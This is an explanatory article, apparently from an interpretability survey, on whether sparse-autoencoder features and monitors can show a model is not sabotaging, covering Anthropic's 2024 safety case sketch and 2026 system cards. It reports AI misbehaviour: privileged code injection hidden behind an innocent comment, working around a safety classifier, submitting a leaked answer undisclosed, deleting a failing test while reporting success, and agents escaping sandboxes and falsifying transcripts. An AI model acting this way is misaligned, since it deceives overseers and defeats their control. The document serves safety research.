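Researchers have compared SAE errors with random changes of the same length to see whether the errors are unusually harmful. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirms an earlier finding that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes the model's predictions significantly more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. Much of the difference disappeared when the random changes followed the statistical pattern of real activations. In layer 6 the effects were then nearly the same, but results varied between layers.

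*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports more reassuring results for typical reconstructions, which behaved much like real activations apart from a small systematic difference. The experiment moved one activation towards another in small steps and recorded when the output changed fastest. This happened after an average of 41.1 steps towards a real activation, 41.5 towards its reconstruction and 52.5 towards a random activation.

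Some of an SAE's reconstruction error may be introduced by the SAE itself rather than being information it failed to capture. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) separates the error into linear and nonlinear parts and considers whether the nonlinear part contains more SAE-introduced error than the linear part. But some of the missing information is relevant to safety, since Google DeepMind's probe for harmful intent did worse on reconstructed activations than on the originals.

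Researchers can check whether a behaviour depends on the reconstruction error by running the model on the reconstruction x̂ alone. If the behaviour persists, the reconstruction is enough to produce it. If it disappears, the error may have carried something necessary, or removing it may have damaged the model more generally.

Another option is to remove a direction from the whole activation instead of removing a latent's contribution. For a direction d of length 1, the edited activation is

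x − (d·x)d

Projecting out a direction d removes everything along d, including any part in the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error, whether or not the encoder detected it. It also removes part of any other feature that is not perpendicular to d. Rotating the coordinates does not change the edit, but stretching them does, as with a difference-of-means probe. A second direction that supports the same behaviour can survive the edit.

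## Anthropic's 2024 sketch of an interpretability safety case

*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, which Roger Grosse posted on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in November 2024, combines dictionaries, steering and ablation in one argument that a powerful model is safe to deploy. The post concerns models at AI Safety Level 4, a category in Anthropic's policy for managing the risks of its models. Such a model might be able to do AI research by itself, replicate itself in the outside world, or enable catastrophic cyberattacks or biological attacks. It might also be able to sabotage the tests and monitoring that its developers rely on. One of the sketches uses interpretability to try to rule out such sabotage.

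Grosse presented the sketches as hypothetical examples for others to criticise, not as company policy. He added that, in the authors' opinion, none of them "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". UK AISI also warned in 2024 against expecting high confidence from safety case sketches. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed deployed models and judged the risk very low but not fully negligible. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) describes how work on real deployments exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. The 2024 sketch remains useful because Grosse specified what would have to be true for a silent feature to be evidence of safety.

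### From features to a claim of safety

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train SAEs or something similar on the model's activations and look for "features of high concern", such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan. They use the features' labels and also check which features fire when they instruct or perturb the model to be misaligned.
2. They monitor these features wherever the model is in use, inside the company or outside it. If the features fire more than a handful of times, they withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.
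3. They ablate features in deliberately misaligned models to check that the misbehaviour depends on them. They also steer features to check whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested.
4. A red team tries to build a misaligned model that escapes all of these checks.
5. The developers conclude that the model cannot sabotage an organisation or undermine oversight without setting off the feature monitor and a detailed review of the session.

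Grosse labels this last statement C1.1. It allows the model to have a feature for harmful intent, but requires that feature to fire whenever the model attempts serious sabotage, so that its inactivity in deployment is evidence against such an attempt.

### Finding features that almost never fire

Goldowsky-Dill, one of the researchers behind the Llama 3.3 deception probe, asked in a published comment how anyone would find a feature of high concern. Under the rollback rule, the developer has to withdraw the model if the feature fires more than a handful of times, so a usable feature must almost never fire in ordinary use. Such a feature is hard to find because an SAE generally learns latents only for things that occur in its training data.

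As a rough calculation, suppose a model processes a trillion tokens in deployment and the feature fires on five of them, or one in 200 billion. By the frequency rule that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary trained on deployment text would need about 200 billion live latents to have an even chance of including the feature, compared with about 12 million in their largest dictionary.

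Developers therefore have to activate the feature outside ordinary use, and Goldowsky-Dill considered several ways to do this. Developers could train the SAE on the base model, before safety training, and hope that its features carry over. They could feed the model transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write. They could tell it to misbehave, but a model that is safe to deploy should refuse to take catastrophic actions even when told to, so the features that matter most might stay inactive. Or they could perturb its activations until it misbehaves. Researchers had exposed hidden behaviour that way, but it was unclear how to learn a dictionary on a perturbed model and then apply it to the normal one.

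All of these methods work only if a feature that developers find in one setting also fires in another. Goldowsky-Dill thought developers could gather enough evidence to consider this likely, but would struggle to become highly confident of it.

The sketch also includes features of medium concern, which are a problem only in some contexts. These should be easier to find. For example, a model can lie harmlessly when it plays a shady car salesman or a party game, so an SAE could learn a deception latent from those cases. The developers would then hope that this latent also fires when the model assures a colleague that code with a hidden backdoor is safe. Feature absorption could prevent this, because a narrower latent for deception about code may fire instead. Deception probes have similar trouble generalizing to new kinds of lie.

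Goldowsky-Dill suggested working through specific cases, such as a model that secretly puts a backdoor in the code of the server it runs on, or an overseer that colludes with the model it monitors. For each case, developers would have to explain how they could learn a feature that fires in deployment only when the model is doing something catastrophic.

The reply in defense of the sketch was that finding features of high concern was indeed an open problem and might not be achievable, and that single features might never be reliable enough, but circuits or combinations of features might be. The example given was a rule that raises an alarm when a feature for harmful intent is active but features that attribute the thoughts to a fictional character are not.

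That rule would prevent many false alarms from novels and role-play, but it gives the monitor a second way to miss real attempts. Suppose the latent for harmful intent fires in 90 per cent of real attempts, and the latent for fiction wrongly fires in 10 per cent of those cases. The monitor then catches only 81 per cent of real attempts. A model might also carry out a harmful plan while playing a role. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspected that their probe missed one model's lies to free customers because of a change of persona.

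Circuits could help if harmful intent shows up in how features interact. The argument would still depend on the choice of units, though, because a circuit is made of units and its size can vary greatly with the ones researchers choose.

Developers could also replace the dictionary with a classifier for harmful plans, such as a linear probe, and keep the same monitoring rule. C1.1 would then depend on how well the classifier recognises kinds of sabotage absent from its training data.

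### How few false alarms the rule allows

Grosse acknowledges that features may not separate harmful contexts cleanly from harmless ones. The resulting false alarms are a nuisance for most monitors, but here they could force the developer to withdraw a safe model. If a model has 10 million conversations and the developer tolerates five activations, the false-alarm rate must be at most one in two million. The 1 per cent rate that researchers often use to evaluate deception probes would produce 100,000 false alarms.

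The developer can reduce false alarms by counting only strong activations, but will then miss more real cases. This is a problem for C1.1, which requires that there be no misses. Misses are also harder to measure than false alarms.

The rollback rule also responds too slowly to be the main protection, because one act of sabotage may cause serious harm. Most of the protection has to come from reviewing each flagged session. One commenter on *Anthropic: Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, a post about the sketches on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the argument therefore relies on two unstated claims: that reviewers will recognise egregious behaviour when they read a flagged session, and that they will stop it before it does harm. A feature that fires correctly but too late to prevent harm would still satisfy C1.1.

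### Whether sabotage needs the monitored feature

Another commenter in the LessWrong thread questioned the step from ablation to C1.1. If a misaligned test model stops misbehaving when researchers remove a feature, the feature probably contributed to the misbehaviour. The commenter accepted this as evidence but could not see how it would show, with near certainty, that sabotage is impossible without the feature. An unknown combination of features might also produce sabotage, the researchers might have missed relevant features, or features might not describe the mechanism well. The commenter expected the evidence to weaken as models became more intelligent and found more ways to cause sabotage.

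The simplest failure is that the dictionary has no latent for harmful planning. In that case, ablating latents one at a time may have little effect on the test models, and the researchers would at least learn that their search had failed.

Feature splitting can mislead the researchers more seriously. Suppose a model represents harmful plans with one direction, but the dictionary has separate latents for sabotaging code, falsifying data and misleading a supervisor. If every test model sabotages code, ablating the code latent may stop all of them, and the latent will look necessary. But a deployed model that falsifies data would not activate it. If the test models are more varied, no single latent will be necessary for all of them, and the researchers may wrongly conclude that the model has no common mechanism. They could fix this by monitoring and ablating the three latents as a group, if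 they recognise all three.

The choice of random seed matters because the misaligned test models are not the model that the developer deploys. If they are fine-tuned versions of it, the same SAE may work on all of them, because fine-tuning tends to preserve the residual stream's coordinates. But a developer who trains a new SAE for the deployed model may not recover the validated latents. If a safety case relied on five latents, and each independently had a 75 per cent chance of reappearing, the average in GPT-2, all five would reappear only 24 per cent of the time. The developer would then have to repeat the validation on the new SAE, or keep the old one and show that it still fits the deployed model.

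A model could also represent a harmful plan in the SAE's reconstruction error, where no latent would fire for it and ordinary ablation would not remove it. Researchers can look for this by ablating every suspicious latent in a test model. If the model still misbehaves, it is using a mechanism that the monitor does not cover. Even if the misbehavior stops, the result shows only that this test model relied on the latents, and the deployed model may not.

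### Deliberate evasion

C1.1 could also fail if the model learned to suppress the monitored features. Grosse considers it implausible that a model at this level could work out how to manipulate its own activations without practice or feedback, but notes that a real safety case would have to justify this assumption. As a precaution, all the sketches require that developers not train the model on any measurement the safety case uses. If developers penalised the harmful-intent latent during training, the model might most easily adapt by representing the same plan along a direction that the latent does not detect.

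A commenter in the thread proposed a test on existing models. Researchers could ask Claude to write a travel guide to San Francisco while activating Anthropic's well-known Golden Gate Bridge feature as little as possible, then check whether larger models did better. If they did, that would be a serious problem for the sketch. If they didn't, the result would be only mildly reassuring, since a model might suppress a feature more easily after training than on request.

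Grosse also wants to show that the model cannot behave differently in tests and in deployment without being caught. The developers choose and validate the monitor's features before deployment. If a model hides its harmful behaviour during tests, they may never see the features that drive it, and would then monitor the wrong ones. One commenter found this part of the case unnecessary because the monitor keeps running in deployment and should catch misbehaviour there, but a monitor that tracks the wrong features could miss it.

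### Validation on misaligned models

In the sketch, a red team tries to produce a misaligned model that misbehaves in a specific context and passes the checks. This directly tests whether the monitor misses misbehavior, which a long period without alerts in deployment cannot do. UK AISI describes a similar role for interpretability, in which it detects misalignment and a red team or other evidence supports its accuracy. A capable red team would probably exploit the dictionary's weaknesses. For example, it could train the model to deceive only in one unusual programming language, where a narrow latent has probably absorbed the general deception latent.

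The sketch relies on only three misaligned models. One commenter in the thread estimated that even a monitor that succeeded on all three would still have about a one-in-three chance of complete failure in deployment. The estimate is informal but reasonable, since a monitor that fails on a third of misaligned models would still succeed on three out of three about 30 per cent of the time.

Developers have had more models to test on since March 2026, when Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours. Making test models realistic is harder than making more of them. Goldowsky-Dill thought that researchers could readily imitate the effects of poisoned training data, as Anthropic had done with its "sleeper agents", models trained to act maliciously in secret. Imitating a model that has developed its own hidden goals would be much harder. Developers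 could wait to catch a real one and study it, but Goldowsky-Dill called this a risky game. The reply took no position on where the test models should come from.

### The 80 per cent estimate

Another commenter responded to the doubts about ablation by describing when the evidence would be strong. Researchers would have to find a feature that was necessary for every act of sabotage in a diverse and realistic set of misaligned models, with very little tuning on those acts. The commenter would then be more than about 80 per cent confident that the feature would catch any particular attempt by a scheming model (one that strategically hides its goals) at this level of capability. Combined with convincing proof of what the model had done and a shutdown, this would reduce the risk from deployment more than fivefold.

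The limit on tuning matters because a large dictionary contains many candidates. Suppose an irrelevant latent has a one in ten chance of passing each test. Among 12 million live latents, about 12 would pass six independent tests by luck. Researchers who searched the whole dictionary for a latent that passed all six could easily pick one of these 12. If they chose the latent by its label before running the tests, six passes would be much harder to attribute to luck.

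Diversity among the test models matters for a similar reason. Fifty models that one team fine-tuned with the same method may all misbehave through the same mechanism, in which case they are little better than one. The commenter also suggested that the test models might coordinate to route their sabotage through one feature to mislead the researchers. This seemed hard for models at this level, but the commenter wanted a test to confirm it.

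The same commenter thought researchers were unlikely to find a feature that met both conditions, and worried that it might raise too many false alarms. Work on dictionaries supports this pessimism, because splitting makes a single latent less likely to be necessary in every case, and the rarity of the behaviour makes the dictionary less likely to contain the latent at all. The commenter also leaned towards other methods for this threat, such as untrusted monitoring, in which a capable model that may itself be misaligned checks another model's outputs.

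Even if a feature met both conditions, 80 per cent confidence would be far too low to support C1.1, which rules out any undetected sabotage. Repeated attempts would improve the odds of detection only if the monitor's misses were largely independent. Absorption makes the misses systematic. If the latent does not activate on deception about code, a model that deceives people only about code could do so repeatedly without activating it.

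## Feature evidence in Anthropic's 2026 system cards

The 2024 sketch described a monitor for a model's features wherever the model was in use. By April 2026 Anthropic was running a more limited version during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. Because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. The model's *System Card* (2026), a public account of its abilities and safety tests, includes a long section of white-box evidence, which comes from the model's activations instead of its outputs.

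### How Anthropic chose and monitored the latents

Anthropic trained an SAE on activations from one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. It took the activations from a snapshot saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The description of the method omits the dictionary size, L0 and agreement between seeds, which would help readers judge what the dictionary might miss.

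The researchers started from a list of concepts that included deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, reward hacking (scoring well in a way the task's designers did not intend) and evaluation awareness (recognising a test). An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting examples for each concept, which the researchers used to find matching latents. They added others they had noticed while studying individual transcripts. Choosing latents with labelled examples is sensible, since it greatly improved detection in AxBench. But the result depends on the pairs, which may identify only one latent if deception has split into several.

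During post-training, the researchers periodically sampled transcripts and recorded each chosen latent's highest activation per transcript. They flagged a transcript if that value fell in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set. A Claude-based pipeline then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups where the latent had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. People reviewed the most concerning of the remaining groups.

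This threshold keeps the amount of reading manageable, but it is relative to the calibration transcripts. If 5 per cent of those transcripts contain serious manipulation and the new transcripts are similar, the monitor still flags only about 1 per cent of the new ones for that latent, so it can catch at most about a fifth of the manipulative ones. It is therefore better suited to rare behaviour than common behaviour. The filter for fiction could also discard a real plan that the model carries out while playing a role.

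Anthropic never used the latents' activations directly as a training signal, which was one of the precautions in the 2024 sketch. It did sometimes fix training problems that the monitor had exposed. These fixes put some pressure on the model to avoid behaviour that the latents detect, though far less than penalising every activation would.

### Latents that fired

In one session, an early version of Mythos Preview needed to edit files it had no permission to change. It found a way to inject code into a configuration file that would run with higher privileges, and described the approach as "sneaky". It also designed the code to disable itself after running. It gave an innocent reason for this in a code comment, which was to keep later file comparisons clean.

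Latents for strategic manipulation fired as the model ran the clean-up commands, and a latent for concealed or deceptive actions fired as it wrote the line that activated the exploit. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe an activation in words, which described the clean-up as a way to avoid detection. The transcript already showed the self-disabling code and the innocent-sounding comment, but the white-box evidence helped with the harder question of whether the comment was an excuse.

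Presence claims like this one depend less on the quality of the dictionary than absence claims do. The dictionary may be missing many features, and another seed might have produced different latents, but neither weakens the claim if this latent fired and its label is right. The label is therefore the main thing to check.

One of Anthropic's steering experiments shows how a latent's label can mislead. The model had been searching for a missing credential, at one point by trying to read another program's memory, and a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Suppressing the latent made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Amplifying it also reduced the searching, because the model called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and only stronger amplification led to refusal.

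The researchers concluded that such latents represent both the forbidden act and disapproval of it. They cite as evidence that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the latent's direction were all negative and agitated, although the highest cosine similarity was only 0.13. If they are right, the latent can fire when a model is about to misbehave or refuse. They also found that the effects of individual latents often changed over post-training, so the results of a steering test on one version of a model may not hold for the next.

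White-box tools can also seem to contradict each other. In another session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model tried to get around the block by leaving a place where the user could add the flag later. Latents for evasion and secrecy fired as it wrote this plan, but the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic proposes that the latents tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. This is plausible, but it means that a "secrecy" latent can fire without intent to deceive.

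### Latents that stayed silent

The same part of the card contains two absence claims, which Anthropic treats very differently. In one case, the model had been told not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted the leaked number without disclosing the leak, and widened the confidence interval so the answer would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

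Latents for cheating and for having privileged information fired strongly once the answer appeared. No concerning latents had been active when the model wrote the search, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the search was an accident.

This absence claim is better supported than most because the later activations show that the dictionary had relevant latents and that they could fire in this context. The dictionary also had a latent for snooping, which fired in a different session when the model got around restrictions on its tools. But this evidence doesn't show how reliably those latents would fire if a model deliberately wrote an over-broad search, since a narrower latent might have absorbed that case. The card quotes the verbalizer's descriptions of what happened after the leak, but none from when the model wrote the search.

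In the other case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model never wrote about being graded, but a grader appeared in the verbalizer's descriptions on about 10 per cent of the tokens. A latent for self-aware rule-breaking fired, but the researchers found no latent indicating awareness of a grader.

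Here Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the SAE had missed the relevant latent, perhaps because it was too small to have learned it. That is reasonable, although the prompt had told the model what would earn it reward, so the verbalizer may partly have been reflecting the prompt. With the SAE alone, the researchers would naturally have concluded that the model was not thinking about a grader. They had no comparable check on the lack of a signal in the database case.

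### Translating activations into text

The verbalizer matters for basis dependence because it has no list of latents. Anthropic used the same technique on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and called it an activation oracle. It changed the name because Karvonen and colleagues had introduced activation oracles as a supervised method, and Anthropic's training was unsupervised. In supervised training, the people who write the training examples influence which concepts the tool learns to report.

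A month after the card, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described the unsupervised method. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer V turns an activation h into a text, and a reconstructor R turns the text back into an activation:

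h → V(h) → R(V(h))

Reinforcement learning trains V and the reconstructor R together so that R(V(h)) is close to the activation h. A description is therefore good if R can recover h from it.

Translating activations into sentences avoids several of the choices that an SAE requires. Nobody has to choose a dictionary size or L0, and a sentence can combine "grader", "deleted file" and "worried about a penalty" without a latent for the combination. But training the translator involves some of the same choices.

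Training the verbalizer requires choosing a measure of how close the activation reconstructed from its text is to the original. Suppose the measure is squared distance. If an activation contains its topic at strength 10 and awareness of a grader at strength 1, along perpendicular directions, its squared length is 100 + 1 = 101. A text that conveys only the topic leaves a squared error of 1, or about 1 per cent of the total, so training does little to make the verbalizer mention the grader. Stretching the space tenfold along the grader direction would make both parts contribute equally, while rotating the space would leave the distances unchanged. The verbalizer therefore depends on the choice of inner product, as a difference-of-means probe does.

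The reconstruction loss also does not determine what the words in a description mean. If the verbalizer and the reconstructor both swapped "holiday" and "audit", the loss would stay the same. Both parts start as copies of a language model, so they begin with the ordinary meanings of words, which makes such a code unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward interpretable or faithful descriptions. They found that the descriptions still became more informative over training in three Claude models, and they checked their case studies with other methods.

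A more likely error is that the verbalizer adds its own inferences. Suppose an activation encodes only that a customer of a fictional darknet shop wants to buy uranium. A verbalizer copied from a capable language model might recognise this as a typical safety test and include that in its description, even if the model under study had not recognised it. Anthropic warns that verbalizers can make up details, but treats a concept as solidly supported if it recurs, especially at several positions in the text. Recurrence rules out random errors but protects less well against a mistaken inference, because neighbouring activations share most of their context and could prompt the same mistake each time.

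Anthropic's interpretability team has also developed a readout that depends less on coordinates. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the Jacobian lens, a method for reading concepts from a middle layer using the average Jacobian, J, over many positions in text. For an activation h in that layer, the readout is Jh. An invertible change of the layer's coordinates doesn't affect the readout because the changes in J and h cancel. The scores of a logistic probe fitted without a penalty also stay the same under such a change.

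The lens still involves choices. It reports tokens, so its vocabulary serves as the dictionary, and a concept without its own token may be hard to recognise. The average also depends on which positions the researchers include. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that some positions contribute very noisy gradients. They improved the lens by clustering activations, computing a Jacobian for each cluster, and learning how to weight each one. Clustering usually relies on distances, so the improved lens may be sensitive to stretching.

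### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety if the model detects it is being tested. Anthropic therefore applied the verbalizer to transcripts of automated audits, which place the model in simulated scenarios. Anthropic used it to read one position at the start of each of the model's turns, and excluded transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned evaluation.

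By this measure, 83.0 per cent of turns contained no sign of evaluation awareness, 9.4 per cent were ambiguous and 7.6 per cent showed some awareness. In most of the turns that showed awareness, the model did not mention it in its output. As a control, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from real internal coding sessions and found signs of awareness in only seven, or about 0.3 per cent. The verbalizer therefore doesn't describe everything as a test. But ordinary coding is very different from a dramatic audit scenario, and Anthropic concedes in the card that false readings might be more common in real high-stakes sessions.

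The 83.0 per cent figure is for absence at one position per turn, and a model could represent the idea of a test elsewhere. Anthropic also built a linear probe from the mean difference between prompts that mentioned a test and prompts that did not. The probe was noisy, and its results correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. At least one of the two must therefore often be wrong or measure something else, so a negative result from either is hard to rely on.

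In a steering experiment on an earlier version of the model, researchers built vectors for test awareness, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed, and subtracted them from the activations. The model then mentioned evaluation less often and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by cooperating with misuse. It still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Deception scores rose slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

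This result suggests that Mythos Preview's good behaviour did not depend entirely on whatever the vectors removed. That inference holds even if the model has other directions for test awareness. However, some awareness may have survived along those other directions, and Anthropic could not steer much more strongly without damaging the outputs.

By November 2026 Anthropic had changed the procedure. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced one underlying model under two names, of which Fable has stronger safeguards for general use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the model's system card reports white-box evidence. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 1 means the readouts show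 no sign of evaluation awareness, and a score of 6 or more means they connect it to a concrete choice the model made.

Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with the 7.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, which is a percentage of single turns. A transcript has many turns, and one turn that shows awareness may be enough to give it a high score. The new scale also measures whether awareness influenced a choice, whereas the earlier figure included any sign of awareness.

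cheema objects that the card barely estimates how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in size or even in direction. That information matters for a safety argument. A model that recognises a test and becomes more careful makes the audit look too favourable, while one that recognises a test and treats the harm as unreal makes it look too harsh.

### The weight of white-box evidence in risk assessments

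A system card reports many findings, and Anthropic uses its risk reports to settle how much each one counts. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview separates how likely the model is to attempt serious harm from how likely such an attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low, but higher than for earlier models.

For the first part, Anthropic cites the alignment audit, internal pilot use, reviews of training data and environments, experience with earlier models, and tests of the model's ability to act covertly. Interpretability is not listed separately but contributes through the audit, since the white-box section is part of the system card's alignment assessment.

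Anthropic explicitly mentions white-box work when it considers whether an earlier model might have had harmful goals and patiently hidden them for months. Ordinary monitoring would not detect such a model. Anthropic's main argument is that models up to Opus 4.6 were not capable of such consistent concealment and would have slipped up somewhere. It adds that a "limited amount" of white-box investigation gave it further reassurance. This is an absence claim about internals, and it is secondary to the argument about capability. Anthropic also gave less weight to its experience with earlier models this time, because Mythos Preview was so much more capable.

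The presence claims, by contrast, counted against the model. The risk update acknowledges that earlier versions of Mythos Preview had, in rare cases, actively obscured what they were doing, and the white-box evidence made that conduct look more deliberate. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the behaviour did not significantly raise the risk of serious harm, because it occurred while the model was trying to complete difficult tasks that users had set.

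In some of the behavioural tests, unlike with the latent monitor, researchers know what they should find. In SHADE-Arena, a test of covert action, they tell a model to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that reads its work. Anthropic reports in the system card that Mythos Preview succeeded undetected in roughly 4 to 5 per cent of attempts in the most realistic setting. This measures how often the monitor fails, at least for sabotage on request, whereas the white-box section gives no such figure for the latents.

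Later changes in the risk rating were also based on model behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the risk rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. The company attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

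The rating stayed at low for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with the rating, but complained that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then ultimately makes its decisions about risk thresholds on "vibes". If that is fair, outsiders cannot work out how the rating would have changed without the white-box evidence, though the published reasoning suggests that it would have changed little.

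### The December 2026 priorities

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its original goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes that goal as fully understanding a model's mechanisms by breaking the network into interpretable components and explaining how they interact. The strongest form of the absence claim requires something close to such an understanding. The team had found a complete account difficult to achieve and now concentrates on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

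Lindsey reports more progress in translating activations into text, and Anthropic now runs production monitors based on such tools. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The feature monitor in the 2024 sketch had a much stronger role.

The team also has a reason to hurry, because developers currently depend heavily on reading models' written reasoning, which may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade, and that the limits of many newer ones are poorly understood. Developers may therefore have to rely more on white-box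 monitors before anyone has measured well how often those monitors miss something.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year before. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) announced a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on AI safety, with experiments to measure progress. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one influence on his thinking. The study influenced the choice of research problems, which is separate from using latents as evidence in decisions about releasing a model.

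OpenAI's best-documented case relied on written reasoning. In July 2026, AI agents in one of the company's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) examines the two main reports on the incident, by OpenAI and the evaluator METR. Neither report mentions activations or interpretability. OpenAI stated that its current monitor of written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor had not been running.

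METR and its partner Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to falsify these transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of those it evaluated. Activations might have provided a check on the transcripts, but the investigators could not query the main model involved. Henry concludes that the lack of any reading of the model's internals does not show that they were unreadable, though he accepts that current tools were not ready for such a case. He cites the Google DeepMind team's own view that most techniques struggle with large models that act as agents and reason at length. Two reports on one incident cannot show how OpenAI uses interpretability elsewhere.

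## What a search that finds no feature can show

Anthropic did not publish a miss rate for the latents it monitored in Mythos Preview, so readers cannot tell how much an inactive latent should reassure them. The causes of a miss and the remedies for it depend on the unit that researchers search for.

### How the units compare

The third column of the table lists changes after which a claim about the unit would still hold.

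| Unit | Analyst's choices | Changes that leave the claim intact | Typical failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neuron | Layers, texts, matching threshold | Reordering the neurons | The model spreads the concept over several neurons | Test groups of neurons on varied texts |
| Residual stream coordinate | Axes in which to store the model | Most fine-tuning, but not relabelling | The number refers to something else in a relabelled copy | Report directions, and rotate them with the model |
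| Linear probe | Training examples, fitting method, threshold | Usually rotation; any invertible map for logistic regression without a penalty | It misses lies unlike its training examples | Test it on new kinds of lie |
| SAE latent | Dictionary size, L0, seed, training text, label | Rotating the model and SAE together | The latent is absent, split or absorbed | Train several SAEs and compare them with a probe |
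| Steering vector | Layer, strength, behaviour to score | Adding any vector that does not affect the score | It works through a pathway the model does not normally use | Compare full outputs and control vectors |
| Ablated latent | Prompts, latents to remove | Rotating the model and SAE together | A backup route produces the same behaviour | Remove groups of latents and vary the prompts |
| Description from a verbalizer | Measure of distance, positions to read | Rotation | It omits weak signals or adds its own inferences | Check it against other methods |

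Relabelling the axes can make a claim about one coordinate false, but engineers can solve this problem by keeping track of coordinates. A claim about a steering vector's effect stays true when the axes are relabelled, but it is also true of many other vectors, and solving that problem requires more experiments.

Researchers can count a probe's misses on any set of labelled lies. An SAE search is harder to assess because it can fail at several stages, and a good result at one stage does not make up for a bad result at another.

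### The sensitivity of a feature search

Suppose a model deceives its developers, and they search a dictionary for a latent that would reveal this. The search works only if four things happen. The probabilities below are illustrative, and each assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

- The dictionary has a latent for the concept (0.9).
- The researchers label it correctly (0.8).
- It fires when the model deceives (0.8).
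- Its activation crosses the alarm threshold (0.7).

The sensitivity of the search is their product:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.40

No single step looks alarming, yet the search misses about 60 per cent of deceptive models.

Suppose also that the developers start with a 5 per cent probability that the model is deceptive, and that the search raises a false alarm for 2 per cent of honest models. If it finds nothing, Bayes' theorem gives

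(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 0.031

The risk falls only from 5 per cent to about 3.1 per cent. If the search had raised an alarm, the same method would have given a risk of about 51 per cent. Finding nothing in this search is therefore much weaker evidence than an alarm would have been.

The general rule is simple when stated in odds. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives it for tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful outputs, but it applies to any search that either finds something or does not. Let q₁ be the probability that the search finds something in a dangerous model, and q₀ the probability that it does so in an acceptable one. Finding nothing multiplies the odds of danger by

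(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Here the factor is 0.60/0.98, or about 0.61. Kaur points out that a procedure with equal rates for dangerous and acceptable models provides no evidence, even if both rates are 90 per cent.

False alarms can make a clean verdict much less reassuring, as measured rates for human auditors show. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had an expert run ten AI safety experiments honestly and then sabotage new attempts at them. Auditors with AI assistance had 90 minutes to judge each attempt. At one threshold, they flagged 51 per cent of the sabotaged attempts and 31 per cent of the honest ones. At those rates, a clean verdict would lower a 5 per cent risk of sabotage only to 3.6 per cent. That is less reassuring than a clean result from the hypothetical feature search, even though the auditors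 caught a larger share of the sabotage.

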